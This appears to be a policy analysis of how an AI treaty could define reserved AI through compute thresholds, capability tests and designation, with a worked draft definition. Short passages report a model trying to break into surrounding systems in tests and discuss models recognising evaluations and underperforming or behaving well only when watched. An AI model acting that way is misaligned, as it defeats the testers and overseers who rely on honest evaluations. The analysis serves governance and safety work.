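Compute at run time weakens the proxy in a different way. A model can often do better if it works on a problem for longer or tries it many times. If a model finds a working attack on a computer system in one attempt out of ten, and the attempts are independent, 22 attempts give it about a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, with no change in its training compute. Developers can also plan for this by training a smaller model and using more compute when it runs.

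Limiting the compute used to train models but not the compute used to run them has a weakness similar to that of the 20 per cent uranium line after officials dropped Hafstad's limit on quantity. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that models that use more compute at run time are an early sign of trouble for their plan, but they focus on training because controls on running models would be more invasive.

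### The case for compute as a first filter

The best-developed defence of compute thresholds is for deciding which models deserve a closer look, a more modest purpose than a ban. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best available measure for this because it is easy to calculate, outsiders can verify it, and a developer can't easily cut it without getting a weaker model. Models that use more compute also cost more to train, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. Regulators would then test the models above the line and base the final safety requirements on the results. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends the same two-stage system and says that using compute alone to decide whether a company may release a model would be foolish.

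Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) opposes training-compute thresholds, drawing on Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Cohere builds language models, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome, and Hooker led its research arm. The paper argues that better data, fine-tuning and new designs can all make a model more capable without more training compute, and that risk also depends on how people use the model. It adds that developers may work on getting around the threshold rather than on safety. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* also doubts that these thresholds will stay useful.

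Cohere gives the example of Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters but performs worse than Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion. Comparing parameters overstates the difference in training compute, which also depends on the amount of training data. The developers reported training Falcon on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama on about 15 trillion, which works out to about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama. Falcon therefore had 22 times as many parameters but used only about five times the compute. Even so, a ban at 10^24 FLOP would forbid Falcon while allowing Llama, the better model.

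Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's essay misjudges what thresholds are for. If the threshold is only a filter, the developer of a weak model above it faces some unnecessary tests, which then show that the model needs no further restrictions. This is a good reply for the EU's rules, but it doesn't work for reserved AI. A ban applies before training, so there is never a model to test, and later testing can never correct the threshold's over-inclusion.

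MIRI therefore has to defend its ban differently, by arguing that missing one catastrophic model would be so much worse than forbidding many harmless ones that even a crude proxy is worth using. The strength of that argument depends mostly on how likely catastrophe is and how much the world would lose without the forbidden models. Better statistics on compute and capability would help to place the line but would not settle whether to have a ban. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million could accept all of Heim and Koessler's arguments and still reject a ban at 10^24 FLOP.

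A treaty can use compute thresholds for both monitoring and prohibition if it sets them far enough apart. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes proposals with several tiers, in which developers take on heavier duties as they use more compute. Only a multinational consortium, or a developer with strong evidence of safety, may exceed the highest limit. The MIRI draft sets the prohibition threshold a hundred times higher than the monitoring threshold. Inspectors can use that gap to study what models can do as they approach the ban, although with sixteenfold progress each year, the gap would close in less than two years.

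The critics are right that no practical limit on general-purpose training would cover small specialised models. Researchers reversed the goal of MegaSyn, a program for designing drugs, so that it searched for toxic molecules. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons agents. The revoked American order tried to address the same problem in biology by setting a line a thousand times lower for biological models, but an outsider may find it hard to check how much of a model's training data was biological. Heim and Koessler would leave small specialised models to other rules. That seems sensible for a consortium too, since states could hardly reserve all small-scale chemistry software for one institution.

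Tech Policy Press's *Why Context Not Compute Is the Key to AI Governance* objects that bias, disinformation and unreliable answers mostly come from models below the thresholds. That matters for general AI law but has little bearing on a treaty meant to prevent catastrophe. Its warning about incentives is more relevant. If companies can't use more compute, they have a stronger reason to look for methods that need less, so a strict compute limit could speed up the development of methods that make it less effective.

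### When a proxy stops working

The Institute for Law & AI studies this kind of failure in *The Governance Misspecification Problem*. A law is misspecified when the measurable criterion in its text does not serve the purpose for which lawmakers chose it. This can happen because of careless drafting or changes in technology.

One of its examples is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which forbids states to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit. The missile complied with the treaty, because an object is not "in orbit" until it completes a circuit, and it still avoided American early-warning radar. The Soviet Union did not agree to a ban covering such missiles until 1979.

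The term "training run" could fail in much the same way. A developer might train several copies of a model separately, each below the limit, and then average their weights. Averaging takes hardly any compute, and a lawyer could argue that it is not training. The definition should therefore cover any process that produces or changes a model's weights, and should add up the compute used to produce everything that went into that process.

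Careless wording can also catch too much. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars defined them so broadly that it included ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to replace it. For AI, *The Governance Misspecification Problem* expects a fixed compute threshold to catch too much and miss too much as time passes. As computing gets cheaper, more developers with harmless projects can afford to cross the threshold, and as methods improve, a growing number of dangerous models fall below it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* counts over 200 models that used more than 10^23 FLOP, compared with only two by 2017.

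The suggested remedies are to avoid proxies where possible, state the law's purpose in its text, review regularly whether the proxy still serves that purpose, and update it quickly. A drafter can't avoid a proxy here, but a purpose clause would help a court decide whether averaged copies count as one model. The court should not use that clause to convict a developer whose run was plainly below the compute threshold, because then no one could rely on the threshold to know what is legal.

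The MIRI draft makes a related mistake. It says that unauthorised development above its limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A company that trained a large weather model without permission would then be assumed to be trying to build superintelligence. The treaty body can exempt safe activities such as medical technology, and the company should have asked first, but the clause still treats training compute, which is a proxy, as the danger itself. It would be more accurate to say that states forbid large runs because they can't tell in advance which ones are dangerous. This would also give states a clear reason to revise the limit when the evidence improves.

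## Adding capability tests and backstops to the AI line

A capability test would correct some of the errors of a compute threshold. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so the test works better alongside a compute threshold than in place of one. A treaty also needs backstops, meaning rules for dangerous work that stays below the threshold or that a developer disguises.

### Hazard and peaceful use

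The chemical schedules sort by hazard and commercial use. An AI schedule could try to do the same.

| AI system | Hazard | Peaceful use | Nearest chemical schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained only to design nerve agents | High | Almost none | 1, like sarin |
| Drug-design model that a user could redirect towards poisons | High if misused | Moderate | 2, like thiodiglycol |
| The most capable general-purpose model | High | Very large | 1 by hazard, 3 by commercial use |
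| Model that sorts holiday photographs | Low | Large | None |

The two factors conflict only for the most capable general-purpose models, which are the reason for the consortium. If states put these models on the equivalent of Schedule 3 because of their large market, as negotiators did with phosgene, the consortium would have nothing to reserve.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how closely a model's hazardous and peaceful uses can overlap. It can find unknown flaws in well-protected software and write programs that exploit them. Attackers want that ability, but so do defenders, who have to repair the flaws first. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the defenders' need as a reason to make such models widely available.

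OpenAI released Astra but limited its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers. A chemical company can't do the same, because it can't sell sarin without the toxicity. But the restriction is imperfect. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, so other safeguards would have to stop the rest. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

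Limits on access reduce the harm that customers can do, but they don't help if thieves steal a model or it escapes its developer's control before release. A drafter could therefore sort AI by when the danger begins. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's internal rules on severe risks, similarly requires adequate safeguards before release for a model at the "High" level, and also during development for one at the "Critical" level. Dangers that begin during development are the best reason to reserve development. A model that is dangerous only once released could go on a lower schedule, where the duties could depend partly on commercial use.

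### How companies write capability thresholds

A capability threshold imposes a duty when a model can do some specified thing. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity applies if a model meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and write working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out complete attacks of a new kind on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

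On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra met this definition, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages. Astra did far better on this test than OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate expert-led assessment, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

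This is strong evidence, but the decision still required judgement because the definition gives no number for "many" systems and no test of whether a system is hardened. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the rules, called the High level for cybersecurity vague and said the Critical level sounded extremely high. OpenAI also wrote the definition, ran most of the tests and decided the result. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework after Astra came close to the threshold. A company can run its internal rules this way, but a treaty would need a fixed definition and an independent body to apply it.

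Anthropic has two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons. Broadly, a model reaches the first if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known types of weapon. It reaches the second if it could help more capable groups to make novel weapons that might do far more damage than past catastrophes. Both levels depend on how much help the model adds to what people could find elsewhere, so an unchanged model would add less once other sources improved. A drafter who wants a stable line should specify which sources testers compare the model with.

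The reserved line would be stricter than either company's levels. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a capability threshold, which takes safeguards into account, from a red line, which applies whatever the safeguards. Astra could pass the Critical level and still go on sale because OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient. Companies outside the consortium could not use that argument, so the line would be a red line for them and a capability threshold for the consortium.

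Some politicians want a red line with no exceptions. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported on a bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligent AI, which Casar described as AI "too powerful for humans to control". That phrase describes the danger accurately but would make a poor legal test, because nobody could prove conclusively that a system met it until people had already lost control of the system.

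### Why a capability test comes late

By the time a test shows that a model is dangerous, its developer has already built most or all of it. Tests can also miss an ability if testers ask the wrong questions, give the model poor tools, or don't know what to look for. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects coming models to have new abilities that the company may not be testing for.

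Pachocki also expects models to become more aware of when they are being tested. A model that recognises a test could do badly on purpose or behave well only while someone is watching. OpenAI gave its models tasks that tempted them to break into surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break in in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI credits Astra's result to better training and may well be right, but a model that recognised the trap would have produced the same result.

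If a model breaks into a hardened system, testers learn that it has the ability to do so, provided it did not already have the answer. If it fails, they learn much less, because a model can hide an ability. A treaty should therefore let a capability test add a model to the reserved category, but it should not let a developer exceed the compute threshold merely because an earlier version failed to do anything alarming.

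### Testing during training, forecasts and margins

Inspectors could test a model during training, each time its training compute doubled, which would happen six times between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. If every test took the 25 days that passed between OpenAI's two announcements about Astra, the tests would take five months in total. It would be more practical to run quick automated tests at each stage and a longer assessment only after a worrying result. A partly trained model may also look weaker than it will after reinforcement learning, so testers would need to give a copy some of that training before testing it.

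Developers can also train several small models and use the trend to forecast how a larger one will do. This works best for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers usually report its logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

*N* is the number of tokens in the test text, and each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69, and a better model would score lower.

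*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) proposed this as a shared measure for safety standards and published OpenAI's own scores. Free Press Journal lists the abilities that OpenAI linked to those scores.

| Log-perplexity on OpenAI's main test set | Ability |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 could reason usefully in steps |
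| Below 0.8 | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | OpenAI expects new abilities but does not know which |

Perplexity has two advantages over training compute as a control parameter. Developers can watch it fall during a run and stop at the limit. It also accounts for better pre-training methods, since a model that reaches 0.8 with a tenth of the usual compute still scores 0.8. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks perplexity is a good candidate. He quotes a commenter from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who thinks it is better than compute alone because much recent progress seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

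But a forecast of a model's perplexity does not show which abilities it will have. Pachocki stressed that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score, so the table is more useful for explaining past models than future ones. Even a multiple-choice result can be hard to forecast, because the forecaster has to predict the probabilities of both the correct answer and the most likely wrong one. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 10 to 20 per cent. If the most likely wrong answer stays at 15 per cent, the model now gets the question right, but if that answer rises to 25 per cent, the model still gets it wrong.

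According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki also says that companies use different test texts and training data, which makes their scores hard to compare, and that step-by-step reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code. An inspectorate could address some of these problems by measuring each model itself on a secret test text. Perplexity could then serve as a second limit on pre-training, but, like a count of pre-training compute, it would miss the gains from later training.

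The remaining reply is to leave a safety margin. In August OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra when it could not rule out the Critical level, more than three weeks before it confirmed the result. It also paused internal work with the model wherever that work did not meet the new standard. A treaty could likewise require a run to stop when inspectors can't rule out that the next stage would cross the line. This would halt some harmless projects, but it protects better than adding more tests when tests fail together. Three independent tests that each detect a dangerous ability 80 per cent of the time will all miss it in only 0.8 per cent of cases. If the model recognises all three as tests, they may all miss it nearly as often as one test would.

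A test result that arrives too late to restrict one model may still help regulate its successor. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's head, Amodei, outlines American legislation on frontier AI. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), his proposals would let the authorities block training or use when a model's abilities pass certain limits without matching safeguards. They would also make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a highly capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait. A treaty could go further and lower the compute threshold for everyone as soon as any tested model showed a specified ability.

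### The 2024 survey and later work

Experts were divided on these questions before companies had much experience with them. In September and October 2024, Schuett and colleagues asked 379 experts to respond to 98 statements about AI thresholds, and 166 did. They did generally agree that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold, that governments should be able to enforce it, and that neither companies nor governments should set it alone. They also widely agreed that training compute alone should not determine whether a system poses an unacceptable risk, which counts against a treaty that relies only on a compute ban.

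The participants disagreed about what role compute should play and how many levels there should be. They saw companies' conflicts of interest and the limits of model testing as serious obstacles. The survey did not ask directly whether thresholds were a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that its questions may have implied that they were.

Later work has been more specific. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) reports that a workshop of 20 participants agreed on two thresholds and four recommendations for AI that does AI research by itself. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) explained how parts of its framework applied to legal duties in California and the European Union, so a company's own wording is now part of how it shows regulators that it complies. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published that November, called for shared standards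 among developers. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards at successive capability thresholds, the first of which would focus on whether people can monitor the model. InfoCom notes that the proposal does not settle how to enforce the limits.

### Designation below the compute threshold

The EU AI Act has a backstop for capable models trained with relatively little compute. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", but the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

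An annex lists what the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, test results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and the number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the European market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The developer can ask for a reassessment six months after the decision. A developer above the compute figure can also argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

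The user figures can cover too many models, because an ordinary model may be very popular. That is tolerable when designation leads to tests and reports, but a treaty should leave popularity out. Otherwise, a company could lose its right to develop a harmless model because the model sold well.

The Act still leaves out some dangerous systems. The Commission's power covers only general-purpose models, so the Commission could not use it for a narrow program that designs pathogens. The Act also defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. As those improve, a model with a fixed dangerous ability becomes less likely to qualify. A treaty should instead define the threshold as a stated ability. Officials also have to find the model, which is harder when the developer had no duty to report it.

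Designation as reserved AI would make a lawful model unlawful after its developer had finished it. The fairest version would apply only from the date of the decision. The developer would have to secure the weights and stop further training, but would face no penalty for the earlier work. This would do little about a model whose weights are already public.

### Approved techniques and banned families

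MIRI's draft agreement would restrict runs above 10^22 FLOP to techniques on an approved list. The generic entries in the chemical schedules instead list what the treaty controls.

A list of banned families misses new designs, as the original Schedule 1 missed the Novichok agents. In 2016 the leading language systems used recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time. A treaty written that year might have restricted large recurrent networks and so missed the transformer, which appeared in 2017 and is not recurrent. If the treaty had instead listed approved designs, developers could not have used the transformer in a large training run until the treaty body had examined it. An approved list also reveals less to a secret programme, because it doesn't identify the methods that worry the experts most.

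The disadvantage is that an approved list restricts far more than it needs to. It excludes every new method by default, including those that make a weather model cheaper or an existing assistant more honest, although Scher and colleagues describe their restrictions on research as narrowly targeted. The treaty body would also have to decide how large a change makes a technique new. Developers would need permission almost every week if a small adjustment to the speed of learning counted, but they could change a great deal without asking if only a new basic design did.

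A list of approved techniques would still let some dangerous work through. A list of 30 allows 435 combinations of two and 4,060 combinations of three, and nobody could test them all. A developer could also use approved methods on unusually good data. The draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes any that do not change the model's parameters, such as prompting, so a list based on it would not cover new ways of using a finished model. Inspectors would also need to read the training code to check which techniques it contains, which is more intrusive than counting chips.

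A drafter could reduce the delay by having the treaty body approve techniques for a stated purpose and run size, and by setting a deadline for each application. A missed deadline should not count as approval, because the hardest applications would be the most likely to run late.

### Presumptions of purpose

MIRI's draft defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Prosecutors would then not have to prove a developer's intent, which is hard to do under the general purpose criterion and catch-all controls.

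The presumption is over-inclusive because it catches even a company that exceeds the limit by accident. Suppose a company plans a run of 9.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and hardware failures force it to repeat 3 per cent of the work. The total comes to about 1.01 × 10^24. The company has broken the rule and should answer for it, but the clause gives it no way to disprove the presumed aim. The consequences could be severe. Scher and colleagues include disrupting superintelligence projects among the coalition's means of enforcement, and an accidental overrun should not help a government justify sabotage.

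The clause is also too narrow, because it applies only to developers who break the limits. A group trying to build superintelligence with a very efficient method could stay below 10^22 FLOP and not trigger it. Other parts of the draft restrict dangerous research, but to enforce those, the authorities would need evidence of what the group was doing.

A treaty can forbid large runs without presuming anything about their purpose, as the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants proposed for large reactors. A presumption would be more useful against developers who split their work. If two linked companies each trained a similar model just below the threshold within a year, the treaty could presume that both runs were one project and add their compute together. The companies could rebut the presumption with their contracts, code and training records.

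## A draft definition tested on five cases

The older regimes and the newer AI laws provide enough material for a short definition. The one below is the author's illustration. No government or institute has proposed it, and a real treaty would need annexes to make it work. It applies to development that begins after the treaty takes effect, so people could keep using existing models.

1. Purpose rule. Only the consortium may develop, or try to develop, an AI system with an ability on the Schedule of Abilities, whatever the training compute, the method or the developer's other aims. A developer breaks this rule only if it sought the ability or knew that the system had it.
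2. Reserved line. Only the consortium may train a model with 10^25 FLOP or more. The treaty body may exempt a narrow model for a stated use, for up to two years, and may test it at any stage.
3. Notification line. A developer that plans to train a model with 10^23 FLOP or more must notify the treaty body 60 days before it starts. It must show that the run will stay below the reserved line even if its estimate is somewhat wrong, or let inspectors count the operations and stop the run at the line.
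4. Related runs. A model's total includes all the computation that contributes to it, except the training of an older model that only supplied data. If runs within two years share weights or unpublished training data, the treaty presumes that they contribute to one model, and the developer may prove otherwise. If a model was already lawfully above the reserved line, only later training counts, and the limit is the notification line.
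5. Designation. If tests show that a system below the line has an ability on the Schedule when people run it in a realistic way, the treaty body may designate it as reserved. The developer must then secure it and stop the training or use that produces the ability, but faces no penalty for earlier lawful work. An emergency designation lapses after 90 days unless member states confirm it.
6. Yearly review. Member states set both lines each year by a two-thirds vote. If they cannot agree, both lines fall by half, but the notification line never falls below 10^22 FLOP. Each run follows the line in force on the day it began.

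The Schedule of Abilities might include finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or building a more capable successor, in either case without human help. Each entry would need a fixed test and a passing score. OpenAI has concluded that GPT-6 Astra can do something close to the first, so the Schedule would matter as soon as the treaty took effect.

| Clause | Older rule | What the draft changes |
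|---|---|---|
| Purpose rule | General purpose criterion for chemicals | A peaceful aim is no defence, because the rule depends on what the system can do |
| Reserved line | 20 per cent enrichment line | Crossing it breaks the law instead of bringing more inspections, and the number moves |
| Notification line | Declaration thresholds for Schedule 2 chemicals | It covers every model, not only listed types |
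| Related runs | Adding up all the plants on a Schedule 3 site | It also adds across sites, companies and years |
| Designation | Catch-all controls, and the EU AI Act's power to designate models | It depends on a tested ability, not on the end user or the number of customers |
| Yearly review | Wassenaar's yearly revision of its lists | The number normally falls, and deadlock lowers it instead of preserving it |

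### Why these figures

European law already attaches duties to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so large developers have to work out whether their models exceed that threshold. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer should estimate a model's total training compute before the main pre-training run. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold.

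A higher threshold is also easier to enforce. An Nvidia H100 running at half its peak speed performs about 4.3 × 10^21 floating-point operations (FLOP) in 100 days. A secret training run of 10^25 FLOP in that time would need about 2,300 of these chips, while a run at MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP would need about 230. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to become unworkable as the compute needed for a violation shrinks.

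The higher threshold gives up much of MIRI's safety margin, and the argument for it does not establish that models just below 10^25 are safe. A drafter who shares MIRI's view of the danger should choose the lower threshold, even though it is harder to enforce.

The draft sets its notification line at 10^23, the figure that the Commission uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose. The Commission chose that figure because it is typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. According to The Stack, about 200 models are known to have passed it, and the research group Epoch AI identified another 126 that might have. The treaty body would therefore need enough staff to deal with hundreds of models.

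The default cut responds to Europe's experience. The European Commission can propose a new threshold at any time, but France and Germany pressed for a higher one to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to an update, although tens of models were about to pass the old threshold.

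Under the draft, the old compute limit stays only if two thirds of the members agree to keep it. This gives supporters of a stricter ban a reason to delay, but with threefold yearly progress, an unchanged limit would let developers build models that would have needed three times as much compute the year before.

### The results

In the table, "line alone" means a fixed ban on any single run of 10^25 FLOP or more, with no other clauses. MIRI's limits ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval above 10^22.

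| Case | Line alone | Full draft | MIRI's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model, 8 × 10^24 FLOP, two years after the treaty begins | Lawful (under-inclusion) | Reserved | Banned |
| Harmless protein model, 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | Banned (over-inclusion) | Reserved unless exempt (over-inclusion until then) | Banned unless exempt (over-inclusion until then) |
| Five runs of 3 × 10^24 FLOP that feed one model | Lawful (under-inclusion) | Reserved from the fourth run | All banned |
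| Dangerous system, 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP in training, heavy computation in use | Lawful (under-inclusion) | Lawful until designated (under-inclusion until then) | Lawful with approval (under-inclusion) |
| Announced run of 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP | Lawful (under-inclusion if much later training follows) | Lawful under supervision, with little later training | Banned (over-inclusion if 10^25 is the right line) |

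### A general model two years later

If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP two years after the treaty begins should match one that would have needed 8 × 10^24 × 3 × 3 = 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. The fixed threshold permits this model, although it is equivalent to one trained at the start with more than seven times the compute that states meant to allow.

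Under the draft, two default cuts would lower the reserved line to 2.5 × 10^24, so only the consortium could train the model. If two thirds of the members had voted to keep the line at 10^25, the developer could train it.

The draft also slowly falls behind progress. After two years, a run just below the line would be equivalent to a run of about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP at the start, and after five years to one of about 7.6 × 10^25. Cutting the line by two thirds each year would keep pace with threefold annual progress, but it would forbid more harmless work each year if progress were slower. A secret run at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP would need only about 580 chips for 100 days.

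### A protein model above the line

A medical company plans a model that predicts protein shapes. Training its 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of biological data would take about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Suppose the model can't write text or design new proteins, and wouldn't help anyone make a weapon.

The Commission avoids this kind of error by asking whether a model is general. Under its guidelines, for example, a weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP is outside the rules for general-purpose models because it can do only one kind of task. A ban can't exempt models for narrowness alone, because some narrow biological models could help people design toxins. The draft therefore requires the company to apply for an exemption and allows inspectors to test the model during development.

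Under the Commission's procedure, a developer that claims its model is an exception has to supply the evidence, and it must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. Both rules would be useful here. Under the second, a company that later taught its protein model to follow written instructions would have to reapply.

In MIRI's draft, Scher and colleagues let the technical body decide on exemptions above the limit, subject to the usual American or Chinese veto. Another version, on the website for the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, requires a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council. A vote gives governments more control but also encourages them to trade support for one another's exemptions, so the illustrative draft leaves the decision to the treaty body.

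Under the website version, 30 days without a reply counts as approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, though officials can extend the period. The illustrative draft similarly lets a notified run begin after 60 days, because runs below the reserved line are lawful anyway, but a lack of reply does not exempt a run from that line.

### Five related runs

The five runs total 5 × 3 × 10^24 = 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The total is 9 × 10^24 after the third run and would reach 1.2 × 10^25 with the fourth, so the draft allows the first three runs and reserves the fourth. The line alone, applied to each run separately, would permit all five.

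The result depends on what "related" means. The Commission's counting rules help, because they include the training behind any weights a developer combines into a new model and the computation used to generate private training data, even data the developer throws away. They exclude experiments that contributed only what the staff learned from them. If four of the five runs were experiments of that kind, the final model's total would be 3 × 10^24, and stopping that model would be over-inclusion. The draft puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has the records.

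Like the Commission, the draft does not count the training of an older model that only supplied data. If it did, almost any small model that learned from a large one would be reserved. The exclusion leaves a gap, since some of those small models may be dangerous, and the treaty body would have to find and designate them.

MIRI's limits ban all five runs because each is three times the maximum size. Five runs of 3 × 10^23 would raise the same question of whether to add them together, but inspectors would see each one and could refuse it.

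### Heavy computation in use

A developer trains a model with 20 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens, using 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 4 × 10^13 operations. On hard problems, the system makes many attempts and combines the best ones, generating 50 billion tokens per problem. This takes about 2 × 10^21 operations, fifty million times as many as the ordinary answer. Suppose this method lets it break into well-protected computer systems.

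None of the three rules stops the developer from training this model. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold regimes and finds that none of them imposes a duty based on the computation used to run a model. Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the training in writing, and the technical body could pause it if the model showed worrying abilities. But once training had finished, MIRI's training limits would not restrict how much computation the developer used to run the model.

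The illustrative draft requires the developer to notify the treaty body, so officials know that the model exists and can test it. They might never have heard of it if it had needed less than 10^23 FLOP to train. Testers would miss the ability if they ran the model only in the ordinary way, and finding it would take a lot of computing power. With 1,000 chips that each complete 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, one problem takes over an hour and a hundred take more than four days.

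*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that any measure of performance should include the compute used to run a model. But adding this to training compute would make the threshold depend on how popular a model is. A harmless assistant of the same size would use 10^25 operations generating 2.5 × 10^14 tokens for its customers.

Computation per task would be a better measure. A later version of the draft could require notice of any system that its developer designs to use more than a set amount of computation on one problem. Inspectors would then need to know a lot about how companies run their models, which many companies and their customers would resist.

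### A run at 95 per cent of the line

A developer announces a run that it estimates at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30 per cent, so the true figure could be from about 6.7 × 10^24 to 1.24 × 10^25 FLOP.

A ban needs a tighter margin, because an error of little more than 5 per cent would put this run over the threshold. Under the draft, the developer must either show that its estimate has a smaller error than this or let inspectors count the operations during the run.

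The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for numerical caps, dealt with a similar problem. It limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but nobody could predict a bomb's yield exactly, so the two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. An AI treaty has less need for this tolerance because a developer can stop a training run when it reaches the limit.

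The draft also leaves the developer only 5 × 10^23 FLOP for later training. If the developer used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, the total would reach 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. To stay within the limit, it would have to plan a first stage of about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The line alone applies to each run separately, so it would not cover the combined total.

Officials shouldn't treat the announcement as a sign of bad faith, since the notification line exists to encourage such openness. MIRI's limits would ban the run, which is too broad only if 10^25 is the right place for the line. If danger begins at 10^24, the ban is correct and the draft definition is too narrow.

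### Signs that the definition is failing

An administrator should compare these figures every year:

- Planned runs cluster just below the reserved line. If run sizes were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, there would be about 8 runs between 80 and 100 per cent of the line for every 10 between 60 and 80 per cent. Thirty for every 10 would suggest that developers are designing runs to fit.
- Exempt runs use a growing share of all training compute. Either the line forbids too much harmless work, or exemptions have become too easy to get.
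- The treaty body repeatedly makes emergency designations. One may follow an unexpected discovery, but several in a year would mean that dangerous abilities now appear regularly below the line.
- Abilities close to those on the Schedule appear in smaller models each year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends using capability tests to recalibrate a compute threshold, and this trend would show how far to lower it.
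- The default sets the line for several years running. Member states have then stopped using new evidence to choose the number.
- Inspectors' counts exceed developers' estimates much more often than they fall short. Honest errors should go in both directions.
- Developers report steady training totals while computation per task rises quickly. The reserved line then measures a shrinking part of what makes systems capable.
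- Chip sales grow much faster than notified training. Companies may simply be using the chips to serve customers, but inspectors should check.

Most of these signs can have an innocent cause. For example, several developers might rent computing centres of the same standard size and so plan runs of similar length. The administrator should investigate before proposing a new line and publish the figures before member states vote. The consortium shouldn't compile the figures, because a lower line would remove more of its competitors.

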